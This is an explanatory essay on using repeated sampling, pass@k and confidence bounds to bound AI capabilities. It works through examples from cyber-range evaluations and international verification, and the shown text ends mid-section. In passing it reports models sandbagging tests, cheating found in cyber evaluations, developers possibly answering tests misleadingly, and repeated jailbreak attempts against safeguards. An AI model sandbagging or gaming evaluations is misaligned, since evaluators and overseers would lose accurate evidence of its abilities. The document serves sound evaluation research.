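# Repeated sampling and pass@k extrapolation as bounds on what a model can do

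## What an outside evaluator can learn by sending queries

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same task many times and counting how often it succeeds. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a task on one try may solve it on the tenth or the thousandth. Researchers summarize these counts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure comes from tests of models that write code. Repeated sampling matters for safety because someone who wants to misuse a model can also try many times. If a model produces a working cyberattack once in five hundred tries, that may be often enough for a patient attacker.

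An evaluator can use the counts of successful attempts to set a lower bound on what the model can do (at least this much) or an upper bound (at most this much, under stated conditions). The evaluator can also extrapolate from them to estimate what would happen over more attempts than were made. How well the counts support any of these uses depends a good deal on who is counting and what they can see.

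A state, or a body acting for several states, may want to know whether a model built abroad can carry out a dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that rivals who have agreed to develop AI slowly could build trust by testing each other's systems, and that tests measure progress in ability more directly than limits on computing power do. It also notes that external evaluation currently relies almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries, which rival states can hardly assume. The evaluator may have only an account with the developer's service, through which it sends text and reads the answers.

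### Levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts them to AI. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (piece of text). White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose.

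Black-box access can be more or less permissive. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include querying a model before its release, querying a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and being able to switch off the filters on inputs and outputs. A foreign evaluator with an ordinary account has none of these options and can test only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that the product's guardrails can hide what the model could otherwise do, and that rate limits may keep the evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access in general remains at the developer's discretion, and cites the pre-deployment tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation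 and the UK AI Security Institute as examples of deeper access. A government that the developer's home state regards as a rival should presumably expect less access.

Query access is weak, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and because queries are easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong here, since a foreign evaluator has no independent proof of which model answered.

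### Attempts, success probability and pass@k

Here, a task is one problem together with a rule that marks each answer as a success or a failure. The scorer is the program or person that applies the rule. An attempt is one run of the model on the task, with no memory of earlier runs. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

Pass@k follows in two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same throughout, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

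pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the probability of success on each attempt is p = 0.01. A single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing a success needs about 300 attempts.

| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
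|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, k, while kp is well below 1. Growth slows once kp is about 1, and pass@k then gradually approaches 1.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If a service permanently assigns half of its accounts to a version of the model with p = 0.02 and the other half to a version with p = 0, the first attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, averaged over accounts. But 100 attempts from one randomly chosen account have only a 43% chance of producing a success, because half the accounts can never produce one. The formula also fails when something else links the attempts, such as a stored answer or a model that the developer replaces halfway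 through the test.

A high pass@k is also less useful to a user who cannot tell which of the k answers is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with computer code and formal proofs. A machine can check these answers, so a rise in the share of problems solved by at least one sample directly improves performance. Many dangerous cybersecurity tasks can also be checked automatically, since running an exploit against a test machine shows whether it works. But if a recipe takes months to check in a laboratory, a success at the eightieth attempt may be of little practical use.

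### The probability belongs to the whole arrangement

A model's success probability, p, is defined only for a particular set-up. In the preprint *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) first fix the prompt, the way the system draws words at random, the resource limit, the rule for extracting an answer and the scorer. They call p "operational", meaning that changing the resource limit or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. The set-up should also specify which tools the model can use. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages has a different p from the same model answering in one go, and a budget of 100,000 tokens (the pieces in which models read and write text) gives a different p from a budget of 1,000.

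Mahran (2026), in the recent preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes the bare model, which is fixed by its weights, from the deployed system, which also includes the prompt template, the tools and the scaffold (the software that feeds the model instructions and manages its steps). Under this distinction, a new prompt is a new input to the same bare model but creates a different deployed system. The choice of definition matters little in practice for pass@k, because changing the prompt can change p, the probability that a single sample succeeds, and the evaluator has to report the set-up in either case. *Frontier Lag* (2026) criticizes academic papers for often omitting the set-up and so presenting claims about a testing configuration as claims about a model. It also cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which differences in how evaluators drew out a model's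 abilities on certain agentic tasks mattered much more than differences between versions of the model.

### Why successes and failures count differently

One verified success shows that p, the probability of success, is above zero for that arrangement, so the model can do the task at least sometimes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a completed task as conclusive proof that the model has the capability, and conclude that security measures must guard against at least that level of capability.

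A success is evidence of ability only if a model without the ability could not have passed the task by luck or because of a faulty scorer. A model that guesses on a four-option question has p = 0.25 even if it knows nothing, whereas no model would write a working exploit of several hundred lines by chance. The bound also applies only to the task that the evaluator set. Barnett and Thiergart question how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another; a success on a test server is evidence about a hospital network only to the extent that the two are alike.

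No finite run of failures can distinguish a very small probability of success per attempt, p, from zero. If p were 0.1, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be about 3 in 100,000, so an evaluator who saw them could reject a value that high. But the same run would happen 37% of the time if p were 0.01, and 90% of the time if p were 0.001. The failures therefore show that success is rare, and the evaluator can use a confidence interval to put an upper limit on p, but only for the setup they tried.

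Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, and Mahran calls it a commonplace that tests establish only lower bounds. This seems right as a claim about everything a model could ever do, under any prompt and any further training. Evaluators can still establish a narrower upper bound, such as "with this prompt, these tools and this budget, the model succeeds on fewer than one attempt in thirty", which can be useful if the conditions resemble those of the threat.

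Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for the risk of misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do, so a failed search is evidence that a capability is out of reach if the evaluators search better than any attacker would. They think this is extremely difficult in practice, and suggest that it may require privileges attackers lack, such as access to a model without safety training or the right to fine-tune. A foreign evaluator with a public account has the same access as an attacker with one, so its failed searches are weaker evidence than those of an evaluator working on site at the developer.

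### Three questions about one model

Much confusion comes from running together three questions that the same set of failures might seem to answer:

1. How often does the model succeed now, in this arrangement?
2. How often would it succeed in this arrangement with more attempts?
3. How often would it succeed if somebody prompted it better, gave it better tools or trained it further?

An evaluator who samples a model repeatedly can estimate its current success rate directly, and can estimate the effect of more attempts either by making them or by extrapolating. Brown and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of how much extra attempts can matter when they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available Chinese model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues for a model to fix. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample each. With 250 samples per issue, it solved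 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in a single attempt.

Better prompting, tools and training can improve a model's results much more than repeated sampling does, as a case reported by Barnett and Thiergart shows. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security holes, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Pass@k describes gains like the rise from 71% to 100%, which came from more attempts. But an evaluator who had only the original counts could not have calculated the rise from 5% to 71%, which came from the new scaffold.

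A black-box evaluator can also try other prompts and build its own scaffolds. Each prompt or scaffold defines a new p, which repeated sampling can then measure. But the space of possible inputs is vast, and as Charnock and colleagues point out, sampling cannot cover it efficiently, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator tried. The evaluator usually cannot train the model further, though some developers sell fine-tuning through their interfaces. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out how a developer might argue that its model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, acknowledges that even fine-tuning may fail to bring out a latent capability. Scher and Thiergart add that a test may understate a model's capabilities because some techniques have not yet been discovered, or because the developer or the model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging.

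### Models that no public interface serves

Everything so far applies only to models the evaluator can access. In the literature on verifying international agreements, this restriction is the main complaint against checks of public products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, describes six layers by which a "Verifier" could check the compliance of a "Prover". It lists three limitations of checking products through websites or programming interfaces.

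The most serious limitation of checking by sending queries is that it misses large deployments that are not public. Baker and colleagues give the examples of disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe uses in research and development. Dishonest developers might also recognise a test from its prompts or the network address it came from and send back misleading answers, though Baker and colleagues grant that recognising a test may be difficult. Finally, a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history. If a model helps with something harmful, its answers alone may not show whether someone removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or they were never good enough.

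Queries could play only a small part in the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose. A Verifier must confirm that the Prover declared its models and their outputs accurately, that those models have the required properties, that no large undeclared work runs in known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. Testing a model's abilities is part of the second check. A violator would exploit whichever check is weakest, so even excellent testing would not make up for an undeclared data centre. For the other checks, Baker and colleagues propose using security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

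A success at the public interface shows that the developer has at least one model that can do the task, which sets a lower bound on what the developer's models can do. But ten thousand failures there bound the success probability of only the model behind that interface, not of any others the developer keeps in-house. Scher and Thiergart suggest that evaluators who tested a model earlier, under better conditions, could repeat the tests on the deployed version through its interface. Similar performance would give them some confidence that it is the same model.

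Intelligence agencies might infer a secret model's ability from its effects on an economy or an army, or learn of it from spies and leaks. Two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect even with these methods.

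## Confidence bounds on a single task

If a model succeeds on s of n attempts at a task, the obvious estimate of its success probability p is s/n. But other values of p could easily have produced the same count, and a bound has to separate the plausible values from the implausible ones. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934 and known as the exact interval. Like the pass@k formula, it assumes that attempts are independent and p is constant.

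### The exact interval

Under those assumptions the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly j successes in n attempts is

P(j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. To find the upper limit for p, start at s/n and raise p. A count as low as s becomes less and less likely, and the upper limit is the value at which the chance of s or fewer successes has dropped to 2.5%. For the lower limit, reduce p until the chance of s or more successes has dropped to 2.5%. The values in between form a 95% interval. Someone who needs only one limit can spend the whole 5% on that side and get a slightly tighter, one-sided bound.

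The 95% is a property of the method, meaning that an evaluator who applied the method to many tasks would capture the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever the true values were. Because counts are whole numbers, the method's real coverage is usually above 95%, sometimes well above, and its intervals are wider than they need to be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) discusses this trade-off and notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level. With three successes in ten attempts, the exact interval runs from 7% to 65%, while Wilson's interval, a common approximate alternative, runs from 11% to 60%. When governments distrust each other, the guarantee is probably worth the extra width.

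Most introductory textbooks teach a simpler interval, s/n plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of (s/n)(1 − s/n)/n. It approximates the distribution of the count with a bell curve, which is reasonable when successes and failures are both numerous but inaccurate for rare events. With no successes in ten attempts, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point p = 0, which would mean that the model could never succeed. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from about −0.1% to 0.3%. The lower end is impossible for a probability, and the upper end is far too low, since the exact interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The approximation fails because the bell curve is symmetric, while the distribution of the count is lopsided, with a long tail above and a limit of zero below.

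Medical researchers have faced the same problem. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, points out that the usual approximations do not work for a study with no adverse events, and that such studies often report no confidence interval.

### No successes, and one success

If all n attempts fail, the exact method needs only one term, the chance (1 − p)^n of n failures in a row. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

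p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" known to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure themselves. They gave the rule for n above 30. After 100 failures, the exact limit on p is 2.95%, and the rule gives 3%. After only ten failures, the exact limit is 26%, and the rule's 30% is too loose.

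Some papers use the two-sided interval even when there are no successes, which replaces 5% with 2.5% and raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They sent one prompt to a model repeatedly and had a classifier mark each answer as harmful or harmless. At a low temperature (the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely words), they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher temperature, four harmful answers appeared and the limits rose sharply.

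More failures could not have raised that lower limit, because no number of failures can rule out p = 0. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which few outside evaluators can see.

A single success does lift the lower limit off zero. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≥ 1 − 0.95^(1/n),

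or roughly 0.05/n. One success in 1,000 attempts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that p is at least about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. That is a twentieth of the observed rate. The one-sided upper limit from the same data is 0.0047, so the two limits are about ninety times apart. A second success would raise the lower limit sevenfold, to 0.00036. An evaluator who has found one working exploit thus has good reason to look for another, though the calculation holds only if they fixed n beforehand and did not simply stop when something worked.

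### From one attempt to many

Because pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k rises whenever p rises, any limit on p turns directly into a limit on pass@k. After n failures and no successes, substituting the upper limit gives

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

Only the ratio of k to n matters. The table gives one-sided 95% limits for an evaluator who has made 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts k in the claim | No successes: pass@k at most | One success: pass@k at least | One success: pass@k at most |
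|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 99% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 attempts all fail, and an opponent with the same access then makes another 1,000. The evaluator can conclude only that the opponent's chance of succeeding at least once is no more than 95%, which provides very little assurance.

The bound is weak because the opponent's campaign of 1,000 attempts counts as a single trial, which succeeds or fails, and the evaluator has seen only one such trial fail. One failure in one trial leaves an upper limit of 95% on the probability that a campaign succeeds. To lower that limit to 5%, the evaluator would need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the opponent has attempts.

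The 95% is a worst case, not a forecast. An evaluator who initially thought all values of p equally likely would, after n failures, put the chance that the opponent gets at least one success in n attempts at almost exactly one half, which is still far from reassuring.

A record of no successes is much more useful when an attacker can make fewer attempts than the evaluator did. If expense or detection would stop the attacker after ten tries, then 1,000 failures by the evaluator put an upper bound of about 3% on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. The bound applies only if the attacker uses the same model, prompt, tools and budget per attempt as the evaluator.

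### A network attack attempted ten times

In practice n is often very small, because a realistic attack takes a model a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

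The exact two-sided 95% interval for three successes in ten is about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to tell whether the model usually fails or usually succeeds at this attack. If p is at least 6.7%, the lower end of the interval, then pass@10 is at least 1 − 0.933^10, or about 50%. An attacker who can make ten attempts against a network like this one would then have at least an even chance of a complete takeover.

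In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten attempts by a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, and three in ten by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported one completion in ten for Kimi K3 and seven in ten for the most reliable publicly released closed model.

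| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for p | pass@10 at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.25% to 45% | 2.5% |
| Mythos Preview (April report), GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% | 50% |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 | 26% to 88% | 95% |
| Most reliable closed model | 7 | 35% to 93% | 99% |

The lower limit on pass@10 rises steeply over the first few successes. After one success it is close to zero, but after six it is high enough that another ten attempts would very probably include a success. At such small counts, the limit also depends on the method used to calculate it. For three successes, the exact interval used here gives a limit of 50%, whereas Wilson's interval would give 68%.

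The intervals for three completions and six overlap widely, so the increase is only weak evidence that the model improved. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same p, the newer one would have received six or more of the nine completions about 18% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives better evidence of improvement, describing the two versions as an early internal checkpoint, close to GPT-5.5 in its cyber abilities, and a much stronger later one. An evaluator therefore should not pool the results into nine successes in twenty, because the pooled interval of 23% to 68% would describe an average of two models rather than any model an attacker would use.

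A second range, "Cooling Tower", shows how a record with no successes can be a poor guide to later results. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but in May the newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. If AISI had made ten attempts in April, as it did on the other range, ten failures would have limited p to at most 26%. With a true p of 20%, three or more successes in the next ten attempts would not have been unusual. The April record would therefore have been weak evidence against later success even if the model had not changed, and its bound did not apply to the newer checkpoint at all.

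Without Kimi K3's single completion, the lower limit would be zero. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from that completion that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access. They also list features the range lacks, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone should check the record of the successful run before relying on it.

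UK AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Zero successes in 41 puts an upper limit of about 7% on Kimi K3's average success probability across these flaws. The limit for any particular flaw is much weaker, at 95% if the model made one attempt at each, as the published count suggests.

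When an evaluator calculates a 95% limit for each of several tasks, about one limit in twenty will fail in the worst case, so among 41 limits a couple may well be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for any set of events that did not occur. For M tasks with n attempts each, a simple correction replaces the rule of three with ln(M/0.05)/n, a limit that holds for all the tasks at once. For 41 tasks this is about 6.7/n, more than twice the uncorrected limit. Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting only for the tasks that produced no successes, because those tasks are identified from the results and the limit would lose its guarantee.

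### How far a clean record should move belief

A confidence limit tells the evaluator which values of p to rule out, but a government deciding whether to trust a foreign model also wants to know how much a run of failures should change its mind. Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any two rival hypotheses. Let p1 be the success probability if the model is dangerous and p0 the probability if it is not. The chance of n failures is (1 − p1)^n under one hypothesis and (1 − p0)^n under the other, so the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio

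((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^n.

The failures are strong evidence against danger when the ratio is near 0 and no evidence either way when it is near 1.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes ten runs on "The Last Ones" in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached about step 11 on average, and it reports no completion. Suppose all ten runs failed to finish the attack, and compare a model that can never finish it (p0 = 0) with one that finishes it as often as the early Mythos Preview appeared to (p1 = 0.3). The likelihood ratio is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so the failures are strong evidence against that level of ability. For a model with Kimi K3's observed rate of one in ten, the ratio is 0.35, which would lower the probability of that rate from one in two only to about one in four. For a rate of one in a hundred, the ratio is 0.90, so the ten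 failures are almost no evidence against it.

These ratios use only the count of completions. GLM-5.2 typically stalled a third of the way through, which is further evidence that its success probability is low, and a fuller analysis would use it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to safety tests in general. The preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor with a commercial interest in software testing, but its central figures are easy to check. Kaur considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful output, and supposes that a model complies with one in 1,000. The chance that the model complies with none of the 520 is 0.999^520, which is indeed 59.4%, so a developer could honestly report no failures for such a model more often than not. The exact formula also confirms Kaur's upper limit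 of 0.57% on the failure rate after zero harmful answers in 520 trials.

Kaur then asks how well such a test can distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction, according to the preprint. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the chance to 7%. A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence about fairly common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones.

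One harmful answer in a test of 520 answers can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate of harm, depending on which rates are compared. When the choice is between one in 1,000 and half that rate, it raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, a larger shift than a test with no harmful answers produces in the other direction. But when the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the same result favors the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would have produced about five harmful answers. A success is still especially strong evidence of ability when the rival hypothesis is that the model cannot do the task at all (p0 = 0), because one success rules that out unless the scorer made a mistake. Kaur puts the strength of that evidence at 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive, so a scorer that wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred would give a ratio of 100.

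All of these calculations depend on counting independent trials. Test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will tend to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction under which 520 prompts, grouped in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between members, are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. If the success rate varies between families as Kaur's preferred model assumes, the chance of seeing no successes when the true rate is one in 1,000 rises from 59% to about 70%. Anything that links repeated attempts at one task has the same effect.

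According to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has made only one trial. To repeat the trial, someone must start over without knowledge of the earlier search. Kaur also asks evaluators to run the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, because otherwise they have no measured value for p1. AISI's cyber range meets this requirement because several models have completed it. If no model has ever solved a task, the requirement can't be met, and failures may come from a broken task as easily as from a weak model. Even with a good reference model, the result will be misleading if the model under test deliberately underperforms.

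The likelihood ratio requires a specific p1, but "the model can do this" covers every value of p above zero. To weigh the failures against that claim, the evaluator must decide how plausible each value was before the attempts, and that choice can matter more than the data. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the model can do the task, and then 1,000 attempts fail. If every p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible for a capable model, the ratio is 1/1,001, and the probability that the model is capable drops to about 0.1%. If instead each factor of ten between one in a million and certainty was equally plausible, the ratio is 0.46 and the probability is still 31%. The second assumption seems more sensible for a difficult attack, where a capable model might succeed once in ten tries or once in 100,000.

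*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice in this way. It also cautions against using the 95% upper limit in later decisions as though it were a careful estimate, because a figure that looks conservative can lead to worse decisions. A planner who assumed p = 3/n for every untested threat would divert defences from likely dangers to remote ones. The paper recommends using all the available information and accounting for the full range of uncertainty. For a foreign model on AISI's range, that information would include how often comparable models completed the attack and how far this one got before it stalled.

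## Pass@k across many tasks and the curves fitted to it

Most evaluations cover a set of tasks. Pass@k for the set is the average of pass@k over its tasks, which is the expected share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts at each. This average depends on the difficulty distribution (how success probabilities vary from task to task), so two sets with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10. To forecast pass@k for more attempts than they made, an evaluator has to estimate that distribution or assume something about it.

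### The unbiased estimator

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. The simplest procedure would have been to draw k programs per problem and count the problems with at least one that worked, but the result is noisy. They drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number s that passed, and for each k up to 100 calculated

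pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

which they then averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n recorded ones are all failures.

Suppose two of ten attempts succeed and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Every choice of five is a fair sample of five attempts, so the average over all 252 is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times.

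Chen and colleagues show that substituting s/n for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Underestimating p raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For example, if p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 67%. With ten attempts, the substitution gives 67% when exactly two succeed, but the number of successes varies between samples, and the resulting estimates average 59%.

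The unbiased estimator works only up to k = n, because it relies on choosing k attempts from the n sampled. No unbiased estimator exists for larger k. The expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two cannot agree at every p. Any forecast beyond n therefore needs an assumption from outside the counts. Even at k = n, the estimator is crude on a single task, because it gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

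Error bars are harder to compute for a whole set of tasks than for one task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against bell-curve error bars in small evaluations. For a set of tasks, it recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a higher level describes how success rates vary. It leaves open how best to construct a conventional confidence interval.

The best sampling temperature can also change with k. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers. An evaluator who extrapolates to large k from samples taken at a low temperature may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with that many attempts at a higher temperature.

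### Why average failure falls slowly

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty. If Codex had had a 0.288 probability of success on every problem, 100 samples would have solved nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues print three problems with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and 100 samples on the last have only a 39% chance of including a success.

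Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this inequality affects the curve. On one task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. But the average failure rate over many tasks often falls far more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the rate by a fixed factor.

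The two patterns are compatible because different tasks dominate the average failure rate at different values of k. Easy tasks are usually solved within a few attempts and moderately hard ones within some dozens, so at large k nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with tiny success probabilities. The average therefore falls more slowly than exponentially, even though each task's own failure rate falls exponentially.

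Two invented task sets show the size of the effect. In one, every task has p = 1/3. In the other, p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, so the tasks range from nearly impossible to nearly certain, and many have p close to zero. The mean of p is 1/3 in both sets, so their pass@1 is the same.

| Attempts k | Every task has p = 1/3 | p follows Beta(0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% |
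| 100 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

For the second set, the average failure rate R(k) is about 0.886/√k, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. Tasks with p below 0.01 make up a tenth of the set but account for about 85% of the expected failures at k = 100.

A rough argument explains the square root. After k attempts the model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and probably not those with p well below it, so the failure rate is close to the share of tasks with p less than 1/k. In a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution that share is exactly 1/√k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like C × p^(b − 1), then for large k

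−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate. For Beta(0.5, 1), C and b are both 0.5 and Γ(0.5) is 1.772, which gives the 0.886 above. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the curve follows a power law at large k, the density near zero must have this form.

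They checked the explanation on two datasets: attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, and repeated attempts to get seven models past their safeguards on 159 harmful prompts. With more attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems and prompts, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers had broken through its safeguards on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no very hard prompts slowed the decline in its average.

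A power law can hold only over a limited range of k on any real benchmark. A finite set has a hardest solvable task, and once k is far larger than the reciprocal of that task's p, the failure rate falls exponentially toward zero or levels off at the share of tasks the model can never solve. A more serious difficulty for forecasting is that pass@k at k = 10,000 depends on how many tasks have a p of around one in 10,000, and an evaluator who makes a hundred attempts per task will usually see no successes on such a task.

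### The study that started the curve fitting

Much of this work draws on data from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues tested how far repeated sampling could go. They used five task sets: SWE-bench Lite (software issues), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, MiniF2F-MATH (mathematics in a formal language that a proof checker can verify) and CodeContests (competitive programming). They stopped at 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite. On the other four sets, they had Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters each make 10,000 independent attempts at every problem. They also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

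Some of the largest gains came from very weak models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Scoring on MATH used only the final answer, so lucky guesses may account for part of that rise. Every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests, even after 10,000 attempts per problem.

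The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 82.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. But a user without the answer key would have gained very little from the extra attempts. Brown and colleagues tried three automatic ways of choosing one answer, based on majority voting and on a second model that scores answers. The largest gain from increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

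To summarize the curves, Brown and colleagues borrowed a form that OpenAI had used to relate GPT-4's coding results to training compute:

log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b.

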